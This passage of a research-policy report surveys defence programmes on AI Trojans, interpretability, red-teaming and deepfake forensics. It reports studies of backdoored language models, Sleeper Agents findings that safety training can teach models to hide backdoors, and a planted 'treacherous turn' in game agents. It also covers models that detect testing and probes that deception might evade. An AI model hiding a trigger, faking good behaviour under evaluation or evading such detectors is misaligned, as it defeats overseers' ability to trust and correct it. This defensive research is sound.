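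Sparse autoencoders, a newer interpretability method, were less successful. A sparse autoencoder translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each stands for a recognisable idea. The institute used autoencoders with 16,384 features to compare a clean question-answering model with one whose trigger was the word "playfully". Some features matched ideas such as quantity or past time, but the institute could not tie any of them to the Trojan, because the harmless word "talkative" produced similar changes. The experiment compared only one pair of models, so other versions of the method may do better.

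Even a correctly reconstructed trigger can be hard for a person to recognise, because it often looks like coloured noise. The institute's FEUD program uses an image generator to turn such a pattern into a more natural picture. In a 2024 competition, 100 people chose from eight possible descriptions for each recovered trigger. They recognised a clownfish patch 92 per cent of the time, but an apple only 3 per cent. DARPA's XAI programme had met the same difficulty, as software can extract real information from a model without helping the user understand it.

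### Removing a Trojan

IARPA added repair to the TrojAI programme when it extended it in 2022, because discarding a sabotaged model can be expensive. Some repair methods reject or clean suspicious inputs without changing the model. Others change the model, for example by removing the parts that respond to a trigger or by retraining it on clean data. One method, SEAM, first trains the model on clean pictures with random labels, which removes both the Trojan and the model's ability to do its task, and then retrains it on that task.

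NIST scored repairs by a measure called fidelity. If *A* is the attack success rate and *C* is performance on clean data:

fidelity = [(*A* before − *A* after) ÷ *A* before] × (*C* after ÷ *C* before)

A repair that cuts a trigger's success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a model with no backdoor, the first factor is set to 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the score.

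On image classifiers, simple weight pruning scored 0.52. A system from the research institute SRI International, which corrects the model's internal signals as it runs, scored at least 0.94. SRI had trained the system on 288 labelled models of a similar kind, half of them with Trojans, and gave it 300 clean reference pictures. A real buyer would rarely have this much training and reference data.

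Language models were much harder to repair. The evaluators measured their general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. These results come from the leaderboard in late 2024:

| Entry | Attack success after repair | MMLU score | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| NIST's example program | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest attack success | 40.5% | 25% | 0.30 |

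The winning entry was only slightly better than the example NIST supplied to help teams package their software. The entry that stopped the most attacks also reduced the model's accuracy to chance. Reese and colleagues concluded that removing Trojans is still an unsolved problem, because even a good repair may leave part of the Trojan behind and a defender cannot be certain it is gone.

### What TrojAI's researchers concluded

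Detectors transferred poorly from one kind of AI to another. Teams could often reuse an image approach for text, but only after rebuilding much of the detector. Transfer could fail even between similar tests. SRI's entries for the February 2021 image round did well in that round but poorly on models from two earlier image rounds. A team with members from Purdue and Rutgers University improved at transfer with each round, which suggests that practice on varied models helps. Many detectors were also sensitive to details that an outside buyer may not know, such as how fast the developer had trained the model.

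Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, presumably because different methods make different mistakes. The gain was less reliable on the models that NIST had withheld. The evaluators also credited much of the programme's progress to the sealed tests, which could include types of trigger that the teams had never seen.

Reese and colleagues called large language models a "security crisis" and described traditional detection as obsolete for them. The perfect scores of 2024 came from only a handful of models with fixed phrases as triggers, whereas newer attacks can use an idea as the trigger. In one experiment, any prompt about computer science could set off the hidden behaviour, so there was no phrase to reconstruct. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that ordinary safety training failed to remove some backdoors and could teach a model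 to hide them better. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

The evaluators also tried to produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. They built simple games that rewarded this behaviour. No agent learned it without help, but the evaluators could easily plant it through poisoned training. The games were too simple to reveal much about advanced systems, but the programme could use them to test detectors for deception that depends on the situation.

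It is harder to judge how much this work has protected anyone. TrojAI's researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Either such attacks are rare or the detectors missed them, which is plausible given the programme's own results on weak backdoors. Defences developed before an attack are still worth funding if one comes later. Reese and colleagues recommended that organisations combine several safeguards, including checking where a model came from, having a team attack it before use and monitoring it afterwards.

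TrojAI did not cover audio, reasoning models, autonomous AI agents or the largest language models. These had become some of the most important uses of AI by January 2026, when the programme's final report said TrojAI felt as if it was "ending too soon".

### AIQ and SABER

TrojAI's detectors could give evidence about a model but no guarantee. In May 2024, DARPA introduced its Artificial Intelligence Quantified programme (AIQ) to look for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and cannot do. DARPA stated in its call for proposals that no methods for this existed. Some teams develop theory and others test it on real models, according to *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a funding notice from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The software company Kitware won a $3.7 million contract to build the testing tools and lead the evaluation, as it announced in *Guaranteeing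 Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

Patrick Shafto, who manages AIQ, argued in the abstract of a 2026 talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, that developers have almost no way to predict how a model will perform once people use it. A performance guarantee would help with ordinary failures, but how much it would help against sabotage depends on which inputs it covers. A model with a Trojan could still be proven right 99 per cent of the time on typical inputs, because those inputs do not contain the trigger.

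DARPA is also trying to build systems that are easier to verify from the start. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, the agency's CLARA programme combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software follows explicit logical rules. University teams can work on robustness problems through AI Forge.

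SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) deals with military systems in working conditions. DARPA acknowledged in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers have shown many attacks on AI, but mostly in laboratories where they controlled the data. On a battlefield, an attacker may not know which model a drone uses, and dust, distance or movement may stop a printed patch from fooling it. A second sensor might also catch the model's error, while a weakness in the drone's software might give the attacker an easier way in.

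The programme aims to set up a model "red team", a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before an enemy does. Tech Briefs' *Meet SABER* describes the longer-term goal as a lasting process the Defense Department can use for its own systems. GARD's researchers could publish their attacks because they tested research models. A red team that finds a way to attack a weapon in service has good reason to keep the method secret, so SABER is unlikely to leave a public record like TrojAI's.

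## From detecting fakes to tracing their source and intent, 2020 to 2025

Many of MediFor's tools looked for traces that cameras, editing programs and image generators leave in the pixels. Those traces change or fade as developers improve their generators, so DARPA wanted evidence that would last longer. Its next programme, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), began in 2020 and looked for errors of meaning, such as a face with two different earrings or a caption that contradicts its photograph. DARPA also wanted software to help analysts work out where a suspicious item came from and whether someone had made it to do harm.

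### Why errors of meaning looked promising

According to *SemaFor*, DARPA's public page for the programme, a forger can often fool a pixel-based detector with a little more data or computing. Errors of meaning seemed harder to remove. For example, the GANs of the time learned from thousands of photographs what an earring looks like, but nothing forced them to draw a matching pair. DARPA's *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) uses "semantic" broadly, to cover the words, signs, objects and sounds in an item, the relationships between them, and their relationship to the real world.

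DARPA expected this approach to favour the defender, because a forger must get every detail right while a defender needs to find only one mistake. Suppose a fake has 50 details that software can check, and the generator gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, about 36 per cent of fakes (0.98⁵⁰) will have no mistakes, and the software could catch the rest.

That advantage depends on the generator continuing to make frequent mistakes. If its developers raise its success rate on each detail to 99.9 per cent, 95 per cent of fakes will contain no mistakes. Genuine pictures also contain oddities, such as mismatched earrings. If each of the 50 checks wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine pictures, the full set will flag about 40 per cent of them.

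### One news item, three tasks

DARPA set SemaFor three tasks: deciding whether someone has manipulated or generated an item (detection), whether it comes from the organisation or person it names as its source (attribution), and whether someone falsified it for a malicious purpose (characterisation).

An article under a national broadcaster's logo might report that police fired on peaceful protesters last night and include a photograph and a short video.

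For detection, software would compare the parts of the article with one another and with outside facts. The text describes a shooting at night, but the photograph shows short midday shadows and a bus in the colours of another city's transport company. These clues suggest that the photograph shows a different event, even if it has not been altered.

Attribution requires comparing the article with the broadcaster's real work. The broadcaster's website may compress photographs in a distinctive way, and its reporters probably follow a house style. If the article matches neither, someone may have copied the logo. DARPA also allowed evidence from outside the file, such as a link to an unrelated website.

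For characterisation, the software would look for signs of purpose. The false logo, the old photograph and a call to burn down police stations together suggest an attempt to cause violence. The same photograph on a website that describes itself as satire would deserve a lower priority.

The forger in this example need not have used AI, since DARPA's programme also included fakes that people make by hand, such as posts by internet trolls. DARPA limited the programme to English.

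### The teams and their evidence

In March 2021, DARPA announced four research teams, led by Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley (DARPA, 2021). Each team had to develop algorithms for all three tasks. A separate company, PAR Government Systems, prepared the data and ran regular large-scale evaluations.

Five other organisations studied what forgers might do next. They included the chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops image generators and could supply new ones for tests. Google advised on threats to large internet platforms. Accenture's federal division assessed whether the tools would suit the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign disinformation.

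DARPA kept part of this work private. According to Route Fifty's *DARPA's disinformation detector* (2019), contractors could not share technical details that might expose weaknesses in working systems. They could publish their basic algorithms, but the restriction might cover a version trained for a particular military use. DARPA also declined to tell bidders how it would divide the budget between the technical areas. It signed one contract, with the company Systems & Technology Research, in August 2020, but the award notice in SAM Daily's *HR001120C0129 Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2024) dates from December 2024, after the programme had ended.

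An analyst with hundreds of suspicious articles needs to know which to read first and why. DARPA chose a team led by Lockheed Martin to build a prototype that would combine the results of all the tools, rank the items and collect the evidence. For the protest article, it might show the midday shadows in the image beside the sentence that says the protest took place at night, so that the analyst could judge the contradiction without relying on a score.

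DARPA's *About Analytic Catalog* (2024), a list of SemaFor's software, includes a tool that can supply such evidence for faces. It searches for the closest picture that the image generator StyleGAN2 can produce and displays it beside the suspicious one. A near-perfect match suggests that StyleGAN2 made the face, because the generator can rarely reproduce a photograph of a real person so closely. An analyst can understand the comparison at a glance, but the tool works only for StyleGAN2 and closely related generators.

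### Testing detectors on a generator nobody had seen

SemaFor's best-known image test used StyleGAN3 in 2021, before NVIDIA released it. NVIDIA had developed the generator with 70,000 public images. Luebke's *How Researchers Use NVIDIA AI to Help Mitigate Misinformation* explains that the company then gave forensic researchers a test set of StyleGAN3 images, along with 27,000 unreleased real images from the same collection as the public ones. Because the real images and the training data shared a source, a detector could not score well just by noticing a difference in subject or style. No detector could have trained on StyleGAN3 images, because nobody outside the collaboration had the generator.

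A detector from the Politecnico di Milano reached an AUC of 0.999, while the one described in Kitware's *generated image detection* reached 0.92. Another, GAN-Scanner, classified up to 95 per cent of the images correctly. Performance therefore depended a good deal on the method. According to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), a workshop report that covers DARPA's forensic programmes, NVIDIA held back StyleGAN3 until the day the detectors became available.

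These are excellent scores for an unfamiliar generator, but StyleGAN3 was still a GAN, a type of model the researchers knew well. The test provides little evidence of how well detection would work on diffusion models, which soon became more important. It also depended on the developer being willing to delay releasing the generator.

### Sound, text and news sources

Purdue's audio detectors convert a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and classify the picture with a neural network. One version examines the whole recording, while others split it into windows of 12, 18 or 24 seconds and keep the highest window score.

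Short windows help when a forger has altered only part of a recording. Ten seconds of synthetic speech make up a sixth of a one-minute recording but can fill most of a 12-second window, where they are easier to detect. Short windows also produce more false alarms. If a genuine window has a 2 per cent chance of a suspicious score, a genuine one-minute recording split into five windows has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.98⁵), assuming errors are independent.

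For text, researchers at Arizona State University built a detector that can adapt to a new language model without labelled examples of that model's writing. It works with seven generators by default, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5. Their J-Guard program adds checks for journalistic conventions to an existing text detector, on the theory that language models reproduce those conventions less well than the subject of a news story. When attackers altered articles to escape detection, J-Guard's performance fell by an average of "as low as 7%". That wording describes a favourable case, so other attacks or models may have caused larger losses.

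Single social media posts are often too short for a text detector, so the Arizona researchers also studied whole Twitter timelines and looked for the point where the writing style changed. This could reveal that a chatbot had taken over a person's account, which no single post would show.

Another SemaFor tool attributes a news article to one of 30 outlets based on how its images are compressed. It can only choose among those 30, so if a forger sets up a new website, the tool will still name the outlet with the most similar compression settings. A careful forger could also copy the settings of a real newspaper. The tool is therefore better at showing that an article does not fit its supposed source than at finding the true one.

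### AI FORCE

In March 2024, with SemaFor in its last phase, DARPA announced an open contest called the AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluation, or AI FORCE, in DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024). It planned to publish a new task about every four weeks. The list in DARPA's *Challenge 3* (2024) has four:

| Dates in 2024 | Task |
|---|---|
| 6 May to 30 June | Tell real images from fully AI-generated ones |
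| 3 to 26 June | Identify the base model that made an AI-generated image |
| July | Decide whether the person shown in a synthetic talking-head video controlled it, or someone else did |
| August | Tell AI-generated audio from real audio |

The rules for the first task counted a photograph as real even if someone had edited it by ordinary means. A detector could therefore be correct in labeling a photograph real even if a forger had pasted a weapon into it by hand. This made sense for a contest about generators, but a newspaper would need a separate tool to detect such edits.

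The July task dealt with the problem of identifying who controlled the face in a synthetic video. A company might train staff with a synthetic video of its chief executive, made with the executive's permission and driven by the executive's own movements. A fraudster could make the same face speak by performing in front of a camera. Both videos are synthetic, so detection alone cannot tell them apart.

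DARPA's contest pages don't list the number of entries or any scores. SemaFor ended in September 2024, and in March 2025 DARPA handed AI FORCE to the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes. The institute was to announce the results and award research grants, according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025).

A later series of contests called SAFE offers much better evidence. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025) describes separate tests on untouched synthetic speech, compressed or resampled speech, and speech processed to hide its origin. The institute sponsored a SAFE contest on video in 2025 and organised another on edited images. Politecnico di Milano's *ISPL-Realynx Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge* (2026) reports that a Milan team won every task in the image contest, including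 finding the altered area and naming the type of edit.

### Did errors of meaning outlast pixel traces?

DARPA's bet on detecting fakes by semantic mistakes inside a single picture or video has mostly failed. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' account of the SAFE video contest, reports that newer generators increasingly avoid the inconsistencies on which semantic detectors relied. SemaFor never relied on such errors alone. Many of the image tools in its catalogue look for compression settings, warped pixels or differences in optical properties.

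The strongest entries in the video contest also used training methods that teach a detector to focus on low-level traces. Several teams compressed real images or videos with the kind of encoder that generators use, then reconstructed them. Each copy showed the same scene as its original, so the detector had to learn to tell them apart by the faint marks that reconstruction leaves. Many generators leave similar marks because they build their output with the same kind of component.

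What an image depicts can still help reveal that it is fake. *CO-SPY* (2025) describes a detector that combines clues such as the number of fingers on a hand with differences between pixel values. Its developers tested it on images from 22 generators and reported average accuracy gains of roughly 11 to 34 per cent over existing methods with the same training. The result supports using both kinds of evidence, but it does not show that counting fingers would be enough on its own.

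The bet looks better for contradictions between a file and the outside world. Even if a better generator draws matching earrings, its output can still contradict the weather in Paris on a past date or the way a president habitually moves. The models of individual speakers that began under MediFor need about an hour of genuine video of each person. The SAFE video contest could not test this kind of check, because its organisers removed the sound from the real clips and supplied no captions or claims about the source. Forgers can also look up the weather, so these checks mainly catch careless or hurried ones.

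Some forensic researchers had doubted the semantic approach for a different reason. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021), by researchers at the École Normale Supérieure Paris-Saclay, accepts that an image's meaning can provide hints but argues that rigorous proof of forgery should not depend on it alone, since an unlikely scene may be real.

*Semantic Manipulation Localization* (2026) addresses small edits that change an image's meaning but blend in with their surroundings, such as a different number on a sign. Its system first finds the parts of the image that matter most to its meaning, then searches them for subtle disturbances.

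### Is detection a losing race?

Pessimists argue that detectors are trained on images from old generators but have to catch images from new ones. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) supports them. Its benchmark used 23 sets of fake images and real ones from social media and art websites. Eleven advanced detectors with high published accuracy were much less accurate on these images, and common ways of varying the training images helped only a little.

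In the SAFE video contest, teams submitted more than 600 entries over 90 days without seeing the test videos. The organisers ran each entry offline on videos from 13 generators and 21 real sources. During the contest, teams could see their scores on six of the generators, which were given false names, while the other seven stayed hidden. For a harder test, the organisers altered a smaller set of videos in 14 ways that are common online or might disguise a fake.

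| Material in the SAFE video contest | Mean AUC of the top five teams |
|---|---|
| Six generators with visible scores | 0.94 |
| Seven hidden generators | 0.84 |
| Smaller set, unaltered | 0.88 |
| Same set after H.264 compression | 0.77 |
| Same set with added noise | 0.72 |
| Same set, filmed from a screen | 0.62 |

Trapeznikov and colleagues were understandably surprised by how well detectors transferred to new generators. A team from Sungkyunkwan University trained its detector on fakes from a single generator and still reached an overall AUC of 0.88, while an older detector trained on several earlier generators reached 0.74. Detectors did perform worse on hidden generators. Three of the seven were unusual, such as one that animates a person from an audio track, but the mean for the other four was still only 0.86.

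The alterations matter more for everyday use. Websites compress almost every video that people upload, and anyone with a phone can film a screen. Neither step takes any skill, so even unskilled forgers may get past detectors. Filming a screen also made detectors flag more genuine videos as fake, which the organisers had not expected.

False alarms remain the largest obstacle to checking whole platforms. The winning system, from the University of Naples, caught 84 per cent of unaltered fakes but wrongly flagged 12 per cent of genuine videos. At that rate, a platform with a million genuine uploads a day would have 120,000 false alarms daily. None of the systems worked well at a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent, which would still mean up to 10,000 wrong flags a day.

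Optimists reply that detectors need more varied training data. Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators because they thought narrow training data was a major reason detectors failed on new generators. The Sungkyunkwan result suggests that training methods can matter as much as the number of generators, though the two projects used different material and cannot be compared directly. Competition organisers have also made their tests more realistic. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) covers 42 generators and 36 kinds of alteration, and 20 teams submitted valid final entries.

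Frequent retraining can close part of the gap. *Online Detection of AI Generated Images* (2023) simulated this process by training detectors on 14 generators in order of release and testing them on later models. Retraining normally begins only after a generator is public, which leaves a period when its fakes are hardest to catch. Early access, like the access NVIDIA gave SemaFor, would remove this delay when developers agree to it, but a hostile government would not share its generator.

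The pessimists are right to doubt that one detector can reliably classify any file from the internet, but the optimists have the better case where a person will examine the result. An AUC of 0.9 is useful to an investigator who has an original recording, several detectors and some knowledge of the file's source, but it is too low for a platform that deletes videos automatically.

### Should a defence agency judge intent?

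SemaFor's work on characterisation led to a harder dispute, because the same altered image can be a joke, a work of art or propaganda. The objection is that a military agency should not build software that labels speech as malicious. An image file does not contain its maker's intent, so the people who train the software have to decide which examples count as harmful, and their political views could affect the labels. DARPA listed intelligence, defence and police agencies as the main future users, so a wrong label could have serious consequences for the person who made the image.

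Matt Turek, then SemaFor's manager, replied that analysts need to distinguish harmful falsification from entertainment. He pointed out in DARPA's *Uncovering the Who, Why, and How Behind Manipulated Media* (2019) that film studios have used computer-generated images for years. This argument has grown stronger as synthetic media has become common. If half the videos in an analyst's queue are synthetic and nearly all of those are advertisements or jokes, a detector that labels them "fake" saves little work. *Securing the Future of GenAI* adds that a government's legal power to respond may depend on who made the item, which is a reason to work on attribution too.

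The reply explains why an analyst would want to know the intent, but does not show that software can infer it. Evaluators can score a system's answer on a fake they commissioned because they know why it was made, but for a real post by an unknown person, there may be no known intent to compare it with. *An Overview of Recent Work in Media Forensics* (Bhagtani and Yadav, 2022) defined characterisation as the question of why someone altered an item, but left it out of the review. Bhagtani was also a contact for Purdue's SemaFor audio tools.

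SemaFor's researchers also studied the risk of bias. One entry in the programme's catalogue measures the political leanings of language models and how those leanings affect the detection of misinformation and hate speech. Such a measurement can reveal a slanted model, but people who disagree about politics may also disagree about which model is neutral.

A narrower use of characterisation is easier to defend. Software can flag that an article carries a false logo, reuses an old photograph and calls for violence, and an analyst can check each finding. The system could use these findings to rank articles for review, leaving the judgement of intent to a person who can be held responsible for it.

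## Programmes outside the United States, 2018 to 2026

Teams from Italy and South Korea did well in the forensics contests that followed SemaFor. Governments outside the United States also fund research on AI robustness, interpretability and synthetic-media forensics, but few do so through an agency like DARPA. Britain has tried grants, a contest and a new agency that can change its plans at short notice. The European Union pays organisations from several countries to work together, while Canada and the Asian governments rely mostly on research councils and national institutes.

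### Britain's grants

The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science and technology department, tests advanced AI models and also funds outside researchers. Its first grant scheme gave up to £200,000 each to 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and other essential systems from AI-related risks, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

A second scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and non-profit organisations in Britain and abroad. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants send a short expression of interest and hear back within two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants spend about two weeks on a full application, with help from the institute's staff, and get a decision within another four weeks. Applicants therefore typically wait at most ten weeks for a final decision, while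 DARPA planned for almost ten months between GARD's call and the start of work.

The institute pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on their milestones. This protects public money but is difficult for small non-profits without reserves, so the institute may pay once in advance in exceptional cases. It also asks for research that would not happen without the grant. This condition addresses the concern that public money replaces private money, though only the applicant really knows what they would have done otherwise.

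The institute's largest fund is the Alignment Project. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend without harmful side effects. The project opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million, or about $20 million. By comparison, Open Philanthropy had put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.)

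The AI Security Institute gave applicants six weeks to apply, and shortlisted 101 of the more than 800 who did, from 42 countries. Staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Under 8 per cent of all applicants succeeded, compared with about 59 per cent of those shortlisted, so the institute made most of its selection using the short first form.

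### What the Alignment Project wanted from interpretability

The Alignment Project included lie detection in its published priorities for interpretability. One approach uses linear probes, as in the TrojAI research, to separate honest statements from deceptive ones. However, a probe may respond to something other than deception. For example, a model writing dialogue for a dishonest character in a novel produces false sentences without trying to deceive its user, and a probe that reacts only to falsehood would flag it. Developers who train a model until it passes the detector also risk teaching it to deceive in ways that the detector misses.

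The project also aimed to improve sparse autoencoders, the method that had failed to isolate a Trojan in the TrojAI experiment. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time, which can leave gaps in what a feature covers. A feature that seems to stand for "animal" may stay inactive for dogs because a separate "dog" feature already represents them, so an auditor who relied on the "animal" feature to find every mention of animals would miss some. Other priorities were cheaper training for these tools, and ways to change a model's internal beliefs and observe how it then behaves.

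One of the awards went to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. LawZero is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This approach makes the system readable by design, whereas other methods look inside a finished model. But a readable argument helps an auditor only if it caused the answer, and a model can produce a plausible argument for a conclusion it reached another way.

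Another award pays five researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, for two years to study whether models can detect when they are being tested. Such a model might behave well only during tests, which would undermine every kind of evaluation. The project's list of priorities had already cited work by Sahar Abdelnabi, one of the team's three leaders, on altering the internal signal for this awareness.

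The 60 projects also include work in economics, learning theory and cognitive science, so interpretability gets only part of the money. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also among the backers. The extra money let the institute support more projects. OpenAI's share, about a fifth, is close to the quarter that Open Philanthropy paid towards NSF's safety programme, but the conflict of interest is greater because these companies sell the kind of model the research examines. The arrangement would be easier to trust if the institute published what its company partners could see and influence during selection.

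The AI Security Institute announced in February that a second funding round would open in the summer. By August 2026, the institute said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had hired staff for a one- or two-year project therefore had no obvious way to get more money from the same fund.

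### ARIA cancels its own plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the closest foreign counterpart to DARPA, and its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, once ran a DARPA programme on secure software. ARIA put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that originally aimed to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. For example, an AI system might propose a plan for balancing an electricity grid, and a "gatekeeper" would approve it only if it came with a proof that the grid would stay within safe limits, according to a mathematical model of the grid.

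The programme had three parts. One group of researchers would build the mathematical tools, one non-profit would receive £18 million to train AI models to use them, and a third group would try the results in practice. Nine teams began the third part in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain the needed abilities anyway. He thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every bid. A colleague suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive at the time agreed.

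ARIA had already paid up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, which were no longer needed. The agency also dropped a planned second round of practical projects, though it let the existing ones finish. In one of these, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

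The revised plan of May 2026 moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* gives a second reason for the change: countries had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper system soon. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

Dalrymple's reasoning is a version of the argument that companies will pay for safety research themselves. ARIA accepted that argument for training models, where companies were spending far more than £18 million, but rejected it for open tools that anyone can use to check the models' work. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on a forecast, and the agency's last forecast had just proved wrong.

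The practical work now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects share £22 million and will use AI to write security-critical software together with a proof that it is correct. This could be valuable for software such as firewalls. If a firewall decides whether to admit a message based on a 32-bit address and a 16-bit port number, there are 2⁴⁸ possible combinations, about 281 trillion, and testing them all at a million a second would take about nine years. A proof covers every combination, and a small, trusted program can check each of its steps, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

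The proof covers only what the specification states. If the specification assumes that administrators keep their passwords secret, a thief with a stolen password can still get in. ARIA therefore wants a central red team to attack each system, while the teams building the software work in eight-week cycles. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity* lists £2 million to £3 million for the red team alone. DARPA similarly separated builders from testers in GARD.

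Much of Safeguarded AI's funding will go towards using AI to make ordinary software safer, rather than making AI systems robust. Some projects serve both goals, such as software to contain AI agents, but the programme now does less for robustness than its £59 million budget suggests.

### Britain's deepfake contest and its missing scores

The British government supported synthetic-media forensics through a contest called the Deepfake Detection Challenge. The Home Office, which is responsible for policing, set it up with the science department, the Alan Turing Institute and its own innovation unit, the Accelerated Capability Environment. On 1 May 2024, the organisers presented five problems to more than 150 people from government, policing, companies and universities. Teams then had eight weeks to work on them, using a shared platform with about two million real and synthetic files.

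The organisers received 17 submissions and chose six teams to demonstrate their work that July. Four of the six went on to benchmark tests and user trials, according to the UK Government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*. The teams had eight weeks, which is enough time to adapt an existing detector but rarely to develop a new one. Some of these entries combined existing products, and others were early prototypes.

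The organisers learned that teams needed carefully curated data to make progress in the short time available, and that files closer to real cases would have helped. They therefore built a reusable "gold standard" dataset to test EVITA, a government tool for detecting AI-generated content.

A second challenge followed in January 2026. It began with benchmark tests and ended with a four-day event, which Microsoft hosted and the government paid for. More than 350 people took part, including members of INTERPOL. They had to distinguish between real, fake and partly altered media under time pressure, in scenarios such as identifying a victim or protecting an election.

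On 5 February 2026, the UK government announced in *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* that it would develop a framework for evaluating deepfake detectors against real threats such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse. Two weeks later, its *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* described the framework as launched and said its results would set standards for industry. Neither announcement gave a budget or a date for the results.

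The government's main statistic also warrants caution. Officials first projected that people would share eight million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. In February 2026 they gave the same figure as an estimate of how many had been shared, and then stated it without calling it an estimate.

Ministers were less confident about detection by the end of the year. They rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians because there was no reliable way to tell what was real, as Mortimer reported in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (2026). The Electoral Commission, which regulates British elections, was developing a system to alert candidates within three hours when significant deepfakes appeared on social media. Ball reported in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (2026) that the commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, cited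 a video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election in which the candidate Catherine Connolly seemed to withdraw from the race.

These positions are compatible because a false alert can do more harm in court than in a campaign. A candidate knows whether they made the speech, so a false alert takes only a few minutes of their time. A court that relied on the same software could convict an innocent person.

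### The European Union pays for partnerships

The European Union funds most of its work in these fields through Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027. The European Commission publishes a topic, and consortia apply for funding. A consortium must normally have at least three independent organisations from three countries, including one from a member state. Outside experts score each proposal on its scientific quality, its likely impact and the plan for carrying it out.

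In a typical research project, the EU pays all the direct costs plus a flat 25 per cent for overheads. A university that spends €400,000 on staff and equipment would receive €500,000. One partner, the coordinator, receives the money and distributes it to the others. Each partner has its own part of the plan, so partners seldom compete, whereas DARPA often pays several teams to work on the same problem.

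ELSA, a network on secure and safe AI, began in September 2022 under CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre. It works on robustness and runs public benchmarks. One benchmark tests how well entrants' systems detect malicious Android apps when an attacker has altered the apps to escape detection, and when the apps are newer than the training data. A detector can do well on one test and badly on the other, so separate scores are more useful to a buyer than an average.

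Two other Horizon projects dealt with false and manipulated media. The Greek research centre CERTH coordinated vera.ai, which also began in September 2022 and brought forensic laboratories together with news organisations such as Agence France-Presse (AFP) and Deutsche Welle. AI4Trust started a few months later under the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Italy and combined automatic monitoring of social media with the judgement of human fact-checkers.

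The best-known European tool is a free browser plug-in for journalists, which the InVID project (2016 to 2018) released in 2017. A successor project, WeVerify, extended it from late 2018, and vera.ai later added to it. The plug-in has had more than 100,000 users.

The plug-in's most useful function splits a video into still frames and sends them to several image search engines. If a clip is presented as last night's flood but one of its frames appears in a video from 2019, a journalist can find the older video within minutes and show it to readers. This works without using a detector to check the pixels for signs of manipulation.

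The plug-in spread because it solved an everyday problem and ran in software that journalists already had. AFP was a research partner and used the tool in its own newsroom, so the developers quickly learned what failed. Successive grants paid for updates, which a single fixed-term programme could not have done. However, each extension required a new consortium to win a new competition, and maintenance is rarely the most exciting part of a proposal. The project limits some advanced tools to registered users such as journalists and researchers, since a forger could use a public detector to improve a fake.

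### Canada

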